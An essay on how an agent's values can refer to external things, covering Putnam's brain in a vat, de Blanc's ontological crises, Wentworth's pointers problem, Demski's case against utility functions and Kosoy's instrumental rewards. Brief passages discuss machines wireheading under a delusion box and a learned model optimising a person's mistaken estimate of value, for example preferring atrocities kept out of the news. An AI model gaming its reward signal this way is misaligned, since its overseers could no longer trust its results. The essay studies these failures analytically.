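A brain in a vat gets all its experiences from a computer. In Putnam's version, the brain has always been in the vat, and nobody who had ever dealt with ordinary things built the computer or wrote its program. The brain has never had contact with ducks, even through other people, so its word "duck" doesn't refer to them. If the word refers to anything, it refers to the computer states that produce images of ducks. Putnam concluded that such a brain couldn't even think that it was in a vat, in our sense of "vat".

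This brain isn't deceived about ducks. When it wants 50 ducks on the pond and the computer is in the corresponding state, it has what it wants. But if someone put the woman into a vat last night, her word "duck" still refers to the birds she grew up with, so the images mislead her. In this table, the computer shows 50 ducks and the real pond is empty.

| Who is in the vat | What "ducks" refers to | The wish for ducks on the pond |
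|---|---|---|
| The woman, since last night | birds | unfulfilled |
| The woman, for the past fifty years | unclear | unclear |
| A brain that has always been there | states of the computer | fulfilled |

What a word refers to can change as people use it in new surroundings, so after fifty years the woman might mean the computer's ducks when she says "ducks". If so, what she wants has changed in a way she can't notice, and no causal theory has a precise rule for when this happens.

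The theories also disagree about whether the duck machine is wireheading in a case that is easier to arrange. Suppose a prankster has controlled the machine's cable since its first morning, so no real count has ever reached it. On a simple causal theory, the machine's numbers stand for something in the prankster's program, and the machine succeeds whenever it keeps them high. On Millikan's theory, the numbers stand for ducks, because its designers built the machine to save ducks, and it has been failing all along.

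### The same offset on another disk

The comparison of selfish values with a file offset also applies to values about ducks. Offset 4,096 may lead to a photograph on one computer and a tax return on another, and nobody could tell which from the number alone.

Let $f$ be the rule in an agent's program, $s$ the agent's surroundings and history, and $N_s(w)$ the quantity in world $w$ that the program's variable stands for, given $s$. The agent's utility function over worlds is then

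$$V_s(w) = f(N_s(w))$$

Suppose another landowner wants to protect coots and installs an identical machine at a pond where only coots pass the counter. Both machines use the rule $f(n) = n$. In a world with 50 ducks and 20 coots, the first machine's utility function gives 50 and the second's gives 20. The machines therefore value different things even though they run the same program.

The reference argument is correct that a function doesn't settle what its variables stand for. But an agent also has a history and surroundings, and if these can settle what the variables stand for, the agent can value external things such as ducks. Valuing would then be a relation between an agent and its world, like being somebody's neighbour, and examining the agent alone wouldn't reveal it.

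The comparison is misleading in one respect, because what an offset leads to depends on where the program is now, while what an agent's numbers stand for seems to depend on where the agent has been. When someone copies a program to another computer, its offsets lead to the new data at once. If someone moved the duck machine to the coot pond, its numbers would probably still stand for ducks, at least for a while, and its count of them would be wrong.

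### The internalist's answer

Internalists hold that what a person wants, in the sense that matters for explaining behaviour, depends only on what is inside the person. They can point out that the woman and her double each write to their warden and pay for a fence, and that a psychologist would explain both in the same way. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor argued that such doubles share a "narrow content", which he treated as a rule that gives an ordinary content for each context. For the offset, the shared rule is to go 4,096 places along whichever disk it is applied to.

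To turn this into a utility function, an internalist can change the domain. In 1979 Lewis proposed an account of belief and desire that amounts to using centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a particular person at a particular time marked in each. Write $i$ for the marked person at that time and $s(w,i)$ for that person's surroundings and history. The internalist's function is

$$W(w, i) = f(N_{s(w,i)}(w))$$

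The function counts whichever birds that person has encountered as ducks. The woman and her double both have this function and differ only in where they are.

Someone who is unsure of her surroundings seems to need such a function. Suppose the woman reads that there is a 1 in 4 chance that the birds on her pond, and every other bird she has called a duck, belong to a lookalike species. A fence would save 40 of the birds on the pond. On $W$ the fence is worth 40 whichever species they are, because in either case they are the birds she has cared about all along. If her function counted only the species that biologists originally described as ducks, the fence would be worth $0.75 \times 40 = 30$. An externalist can also get 40 by letting her surroundings in each possible world determine which birds count there, but the resulting function is the same as $W$.

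The woman may receive the same letters in two centred worlds, one with 50 ducks on the pond and one with 10. $W$ gives these worlds different values, so it is not a function of sensory input. An internalist can therefore say that what she wants depends only on what is in her head, even though the pond determines whether she gets it.

Internalists still have to deal with Putnam's reinterpretations. "The birds I grew up beside" picks out ducks only if "birds" and "beside" already refer to something. David Chalmers argues in *Constructing the World* (2012) that some basic concepts, such as cause and conscious experience, are immune to Twin Earth cases, and that we can use them to fix what the rest refer to. Lewis answered that some classes of things, such as a species of bird, are more natural than the contrived classes in Putnam's examples, and so are better candidates for reference. But whether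 a class is natural is a fact about the world, so an internalist who accepts Lewis's answer has to accept that what the woman wants depends partly on the world.

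## Stating what is valued when the agent has only a model

Suppose the woman's word "duck" does refer to ducks, and she asks an engineer to build a machine that values them. The program will contain only a model of the pond, so the engineer has to write a rule for which part of the model to count. Theories of reference try to explain what a variable already stands for, but the engineer needs a rule that still works when the machine changes to a model nobody has seen yet.

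### Three programs for one pond

A model of the pond can be a program that takes in the machine's actions and returns the counter's readings. Suppose the counter shows 64 birds on the first morning, and the reading halves after every night on which the gate stays open. Here are three programs that fit:

| Program | Stored at first | After one open night | After two open nights | Reading returned |
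|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tally | $x = 64$ | $x = 32$ | $x = 16$ | $x$ |
| Losses | $x = 0$ | $x = 32$ | $x = 48$ | $64 - x$ |
| Two species | $x = 24$, $y = 40$ | $x = 12$, $y = 20$ | $x = 6$, $y = 10$ | $x + y$ |

All three return 64, 32 and 16, and they will always agree, whatever the machine does with the gate. Suppose the engineer writes the rule "make $x$ as large as possible". Two machines with this rule and the same percepts can do opposite things. One that models the pond with Tally will shut the gate, while one that uses Losses will open it, because in Losses $x$ is the number of birds that the foxes have eaten.

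In the third program, $x$ might be ducks and $y$ coots, which the counter cannot tell apart. Suppose the machine can also clear some reeds, which drives out ten ducks and lets in ten coots. The reading stays at 64. The pond is worse by ten if we count $x$, better by ten if we count $y$, and unchanged if we count $x + y$. The percepts give no reason to prefer any of these counts, so the designer has to choose.

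Mennen's formula and Hibbard's model-based utility functions both depend on a rule of this kind but don't supply one. A preference for simpler programs doesn't supply one either. It might lead the machine to use Tally, which stores one number instead of two, but Tally has no separate variable for ducks.

### Carrying values from an old model to a new one

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied what happens when an agent changes its model. He uses "ontology" to mean the states and objects that a model contains. If the utility function refers to items in the old ontology that the new one lacks, the agent can't evaluate anything until it has translated the function. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, where its designers defined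 temperature by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all.

AIXI avoids this problem because its utility depends only on percepts, and the possible sequences of percepts are the same under every model. De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. Each action moves the model from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces a percept with certain probabilities. Write $T^a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $A$ for the table of percept probabilities, with a subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. The aim is to find a translation $\phi$ that turns each new state $s$ into a probability distribution over old states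 $s'$. The value of a new state is then an average of old values:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s')$$

To find $\phi$, de Blanc also looks for a translation $\psi$ in the other direction. (He writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, though it need not be an exact inverse.) In a good pair, each model can stand in for the other:

$$T_1^a \approx \psi\, T_0^a\, \phi \qquad A_1 \approx A_0\, \phi \qquad T_0^a \approx \phi\, T_1^a\, \psi \qquad A_0 \approx A_1\, \psi$$

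The first condition is easiest to read from right to left. Translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the effect of the action, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. De Blanc measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution $p$ with an approximation $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

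If something is certain to happen and the approximation gives it a probability of one half, the penalty is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The penalty grows as that probability shrinks, and it is infinite if the approximation rules out something that can happen. The best translation is the one with the smallest total penalty, which does not depend on how the states are labeled.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. A simple search program started from random translations and improved them in small steps. It stopped at several different answers, and the best of ten runs was this:

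| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand end of the longer corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had instead wanted to stand second from the left, that place in the longer corridor would get 1 and the middle place about a half.

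The translation is much more accurate at the ends of the corridor than in the middle. An agent that steps right from the fourth place of the new corridor correctly predicts, by way of the old model, that it will reach the fifth. If it steps right from the second place, the same method gives the fourth place a probability of 0.715 and the third place, where it will actually be, only 0.283. The translation is accurate at the ends because the agent can see them. This makes the example easy, since a utility function over percepts that equals 1 whenever the agent sees the right-hand end would have carried over to the new model without translation.

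The pond is a harder test. Suppose the engineer's rule is to count $x$ in Tally, and the machine then switches to Losses. Only one state of each program produces a given reading, so the translation has to match $x = 0$ in Losses with $x = 64$ in Tally, and the machine goes on shutting the gate. But if the machine switches to Two species instead, a pond with 24 ducks and 40 coots gives a reading of 64, which only $x = 64$ produces in Tally. The translated function is therefore $x + y$, and the machine values coots as much as ducks. The method works when the new model only records the same things differently, but it cannot supply a distinction that the old model lacked. Perhaps the woman would be glad of the coots, but neither program contains any information about that.

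De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. He wanted to open the problem for others, and he suggests studying how people handle such crises. For example, people still wanted warm houses after physicists gave up the theory that heat is a fluid. He also mentions a different approach, in which the designer gives utilities to only some states of a single model and the agent generalises to the rest.

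### Values that refer to parts of a model

The same difficulty arises when one agent tries to help another. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) points out that most of what people care about consists of latent variables, which are quantities in a model that an agent infers rather than observes, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. A person wants strangers she will never meet to be happy, not merely to look happy to her. Yet "happiness" and "strangers" are parts of her model, and the model could be wrong about what exists. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to actually be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what a machine trying to help this person should do.

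He sets the problem out for an idealised person who stands outside the world, as AIXI does, and who reasons perfectly. Let $M$ be her model, $X$ all the variables in it and $u$ her utility function. She picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_M[\,u(X) \mid a\,]$$

The agent never has to work out $u(X)$ itself. If $u$ adds up the happiness of a million strangers and the number of ducks on a pond, and her decision about a fence affects only the ducks, she can compare her two options by the number of ducks alone. So she can value people she has never thought about. No one can learn from her choices how much she values them, because she cannot affect them.

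Suppose a machine with a better model, $M'$, is meant to maximise $u$ on her behalf. It must identify which variables in $M'$, if any, correspond to those in $X$, and this requires a definition of "correspond". Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because to her the variables in $X$ feel like pointers to things in the world. He considers this problem, rather than the values themselves, the main conceptual barrier to building machines that do what people want.

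Asking the person does not avoid this problem. Suppose a machine shows her pictures of possible worlds, some with a genocide taking place in a distant country, and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if its pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but she doesn't notice the genocide if they don't. The machine may conclude that she prefers genocides that stay out of the news, and so learn to maximise her estimate of $u$ from the pictures rather than $u$ itself.

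The machine could instead describe its possible actions and let her rank them. This works if she can calculate all the consequences, her model predicts them correctly, and the actions fit into her model. A person from before modern science, for example, could not have ranked a plan that involved genetic engineering.

Suppose the woman believes that a spirit guards the pond, and wants the spirit to be content and the ducks to live. If the machine plans with her model, it may leave offerings for the spirit instead of mending the fence. If it plans with its own model, it will mend the fence, but it has no variable for the spirit's contentment. It could ignore the spirit, or it could promote whatever she took to be signs of the spirit's contentment, such as clear water and quiet reeds. Wentworth grants that some pointers don't refer to anything real, but he doesn't propose a rule for these cases.

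He is more hopeful about trees. Someone who has examined one tree can predict much about the next, so an alien with a completely different model would still have reason to recognise the pattern. This suggests that a variable corresponds to something in the world if other good models must include an equivalent to predict well. This test would help distinguish ducks from coots if they bred in different months, since a model that separated them would then predict the readings better. When foxes take half of each and the counter registers both alike, separating them doesn't improve any prediction, so the test gives no reason to separate them.

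Another option is to give the machine the woman's prior as well as her utility function. Then nothing needs translating, and evidence that would convince her there is no spirit would also convince the machine. The machine would also never act on a belief she would consider unfounded. But people hold mistaken beliefs that they would not want a powerful machine to copy. The designer would presumably want the beliefs the woman would hold on reflection, and those are no easier to write down than her values.

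### Utility without complete worlds

Mennen's formula and the translation both begin with complete worlds and the values of those worlds. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that this starting point creates some of the trouble. He is not rejecting expected utility theory. His target is a view he calls reductive utility, which makes three claims:

- An agent's beliefs are about which complete physical configuration the universe is in.
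- Its preferences are a function from these configurations to numbers.
- That function is computable, so that a program can calculate its value as precisely as anyone likes.

Under the first two claims, if the universe consists of quarks and the woman cares about ducks, her utility function must contain a duck detector that works on quarks. She has never had one, and people cared about ducks long before anyone had heard of quarks. The view also implies that once she knows every physical fact, she can't still be unsure how much a duck's life is worth, unless the answer is one of those facts.

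Against the third claim, Demski describes an agent that gets a utility of 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. It may wait as long as it likes. A string of digits can represent a world, with a 1 for the day of the push and a 0 for every other day. To calculate the utility, a program can read the string until it finds a 1. If the string is all zeros, the program never finishes, because after any number of zeros there might still be a 1. No program can calculate the utility for every complete world, even though the preference is easy to understand.

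Demski's alternative comes from Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Jeffrey made propositions the objects of both belief and desire. An agent can consider both how likely rain is and how welcome it would be. Its own acts are propositions too. This avoids an awkward requirement of Savage's theory, that the agent have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, even one that assigns "I drink lemonade in hot weather" to a state in which the weather is cold. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes the propositions as those the agent can meaningfully entertain, including ones about what it will do and believe.

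The agent can combine propositions with "and", "or" and "not". A complete world would be a proposition so specific that it settled every question, and the theory doesn't assume that there are any. Bolker's axioms in fact imply that any proposition can be divided further. Values attach to propositions directly, and what keeps them in order is an averaging rule. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, then

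$$U(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,U(A) + P(B)\,U(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Suppose the woman gives a probability of 0.3 to there being mallards on the pond, which she values at 10, and a probability of 0.1 to there being teal but no mallards, which she values at 6. The value of there being mallards or teal is then

$$\frac{0.3 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6}{0.3 + 0.1} = 9$$

She can do this without knowing what else is true in the worlds where there are mallards. Later she learns that many mallards have farmyard ducks among their ancestors. She now gives 0.1 to there being pure mallards and 0.2 to there being only mixed ones. If the pure ones are worth 16 to her, the mixed ones must be worth 7, because

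$$\frac{0.1 \times 16 + 0.2 \times 7}{0.3} = 10$$

Her old value for mallards still holds, and the new distinction fits inside it. In principle, she could go on to add propositions about atoms and quarks alongside the ones about ducks, and she would not have to derive the value of the ducks from the new propositions.

The rule also gives the values that we got earlier by averaging over worlds. Suppose the woman thinks the probability that she will send money for the fence is 0.5. The probability that she sends it and the ducks live is then 0.4, and the probability that she sends it and they die is 0.1. If the ducks living has value 1 and their dying has value 0, the proposition "I send money" is worth $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. An interaction history is also a proposition, so "I sent money and saw ducks" has a value, as does "the ducks are alive".

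Demski starts from what the agent can think about, which includes tables, ducks and quarks. The agent infers all of these from its senses, just as de Blanc's deciding agent models a future that contains more than its own mind. One reviewer of Demski's post summarized it as saying that beliefs are about one's own experiences and thoughts instead of the universe. Demski doesn't propose this, and it would bring back the reduction.

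Demski's agent can also deal with the button. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Its expected utility at the start is 0. After one day without a push, the probability that it will ever push the button falls to 1/3, and the expected utility to about −3.3. After two such days they are 1/5 and −6. Each step is simple arithmetic, though no program can calculate the utility of every complete world. (The agent would in fact push the button on the first day, since that is worth 10.)

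### What the propositions leave open

In a review of Demski's post, Kosoy agreed that the problem of ontology is real but thought that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework offers only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it changes their values as it makes observations. It would also need theorems showing that such agents do well.

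The mallards illustrate her complaint. The averaging rule is satisfied if pure mallards are worth 16 and mixed ones 7, but also if both are worth 10, or if pure ones are worth 4 and mixed ones 13. This freedom is harmless for the woman, who presumably knows which she prefers. But an engineer's machine has only the old value and the new distinction, and the rule isn't enough to determine the new values from these. The machine has the same problem when it discovers that some of the birds on the pond are coots.

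Kosoy also denies that solving the problem requires giving up utility functions. She points to her theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism, which replaces ordinary averages with ones suited to an agent whose uncertainty doesn't fit a single probability distribution. Its main drawback is a restriction on utility functions that she calls the monotonicity principle.

On computability, she doubts anyone needs preferences like the one about the button, and she argues that Demski's arithmetic depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random by tossing a coin for each bit, and the button goes down on day $n$ if the program halts after exactly $n$ steps. A computer can calculate the chance of a push on any given day. But the chance that the button is ever pushed is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can calculate to arbitrary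 precision, so an agent with these beliefs could not work out the expected utility of waiting.

Demski later wrote that he had combined independent points. One can attach beliefs and values to propositions without requiring uncomputable preferences, and he had presented the choice as all or nothing to make the contrast clear. He also credited most of the ideas to Jeffrey. The version he favours rests on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. In that theory, an agent may revise its expectations in any way that a clever bettor could not easily exploit, and utility becomes another quantity it keeps estimating. He concedes that if waiting brings some benefit, such an agent might put off pushing the button forever while always expecting to push it eventually. Its beliefs would be coherent, but the people who built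 it might well object.

### Values that an experiment could reveal

Kosoy's work on imperceptible rewards keeps the utility function but changes what it is defined over. In the example she used to illustrate regret, a good state and a bad state always look the same to the agent. She compares this to Alice caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition affects nothing Alice could observe. The people Alice's donations save are different, because someone could check on them.

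She concludes that rewards should not attach to the states of a model, which are only labels. They should attach to what she calls instrumental states. An instrumental state $\mu$ is a complete list of the probabilities

$$\mu(o \mid h\,a)$$

where $h$ is any sequence of actions and percepts from now on, $a$ is the next action and $o$ is a percept that might follow. It describes how the world would respond to everything the agent might do. Two situations are the same instrumental state if no course of action could tell them apart, even statistically.

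This gives every model a reward function automatically. The reward for a state of any model is the reward assigned to the pattern of responses the model would produce from that state. The machine at the pond could change from Tally to Losses without translating anything, because Tally responds to the gate from $x = 64$ exactly as Losses does from $x = 0$.

Kosoy requires the reward function $R$ to be continuous and affine. Continuity means roughly that differences which only very long experiments could reveal make little difference to the reward. "Affine" means that if $\mu$ responds exactly like a lottery with a probability $p$ of $\mu_1$ and $1-p$ of $\mu_2$, then

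$$R(\mu) = p\,R(\mu_1) + (1-p)\,R(\mu_2)$$

No experiment could distinguish such a state from the lottery, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem values a lottery by its average.

Her first theorem shows that these reward functions are the ones that experiments can estimate. An experiment here is a policy that is certain to stop in any environment, together with a bounded score for each result. The average score of any experiment is a continuous affine function of the state in which it began. Conversely, every continuous affine function with values between 0 and 1 is the average score of some experiment whose individual scores lie between −2 and 2.

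The camera at the pond shows how this can work. It is right nine times out of ten, and we want a reward of 1 if the ducks are alive and 0 if they are dead. Let the experiment be to look once, and score 1.125 for an image of ducks and −0.125 for an image of an empty pond. The average scores are

$$\text{alive: } 0.9 \times 1.125 - 0.1 \times 0.125 = 1 \qquad \text{dead: } 0.1 \times 1.125 - 0.9 \times 0.125 = 0$$

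A single image can give a misleading score, but the average score is exactly right. If the camera were right only half the time, each image would be equally likely in either case, so no pair of scores would average to the right value in both.

The agent can earn the reward without carrying out the experiment. Kosoy imagines a machine whose goal is to have paperclips. It has a black box with levers on the outside that control tools for bending scrap metal inside, where mice run about and cause damage. The machine can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the tools jerk and ruin whatever they have made. To have paperclips in the box, it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. Its reward depends on what it would see if it looked, so the reward is not simply a function of the percepts it receives. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024)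 also drops the usual assumption that a learning agent always observes its reward.

The second theorem is about learning. It limits the agent's Bayesian regret, its expected shortfall against an agent that knew the true environment, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the agent can see which state it is in. It may not know what the state means, like a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight and doesn't yet know which metal is heavier.
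- The agent knows an experiment that estimates the reward of each state, and the expected length of the experiment has an upper limit, $t$.
- There are no traps, meaning that no mistake costs the agent more than a limited amount, $\tau$, however much it cares about the future.

If each reward counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, there is a family of policies whose average regret per step is, for $\gamma$ close enough to 1, at most about

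$$C\,\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t)(D_1 + 1)(D_2 + 1)(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure how varied the possible reward functions are. The factor that depends on $\gamma$ is 0.19 when $\gamma$ is 0.999 and 0.024 when $\gamma$ is 0.999999, and it approaches zero as the agent becomes more patient. A sufficiently patient agent can therefore learn to pursue something it doesn't directly perceive and do almost as well as if it had known the facts from the start. The theorem doesn't cover the woman's case, though, because the state of the pond is hidden from her. Kosoy left that case for later work.

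### The price of requiring an experiment

Requiring an experiment excludes some values that people seem to have. Suppose you can never find out whether the friend who needs pill A recovered. Once he has swallowed the pill, no experiment you can run will tell you whether he is alive, so a purely instrumental reward must treat both cases alike, though most people do not. Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the interaction history as well as the instrumental state. Such a reward could give a higher score to a history in which you read on the packet that the pill contained the medicine, but the function would then have to include a judgement about what the packet shows, as a translated function does.

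A delusion box, such as a program on the cable, causes the same trouble if it is perfect and nobody can ever remove it. The deluded state and the real one are then the same instrumental state, so the machine counts the illusion as a success. If someone can remove the program, the machine could discover that there are only 30 ducks, so the two are different instrumental states and can have different rewards.

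Kosoy discusses the problem that death poses for her theory. A bodyguard robot might have to block a bullet with its body to save someone. Her theory assumes that percepts never stop, so one could add a special percept that the robot receives forever after its destruction. But then all deaths are the same instrumental state, whether or not the person survives, so the robot has no reason to prefer a death that saves the person. Allowing different rewards for states that the agent can't distinguish solves this, but her guarantees about learning are lost. She suggests that an adviser who knows which actions are dangerous might make it possible to recover those guarantees, but she had not proved this.

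The engineer also has to specify the reward function. A natural way would be to write it for one model, such as Tally, and extend it to all instrumental states. Kosoy sees no reason to think that de Blanc's translation would produce an affine function, and she leaves the choice of method open. She mentions the idea of taking the extension with the shortest description. Suppose the machine began with only the counter and a rule to count $x$ in Tally, and the engineer later adds a camera that shows the birds' bills. Ducks and coots are now different instrumental states, so a reward function can treat them differently. But the shortest extension of the old rule may well still count every bird that passes the counter.
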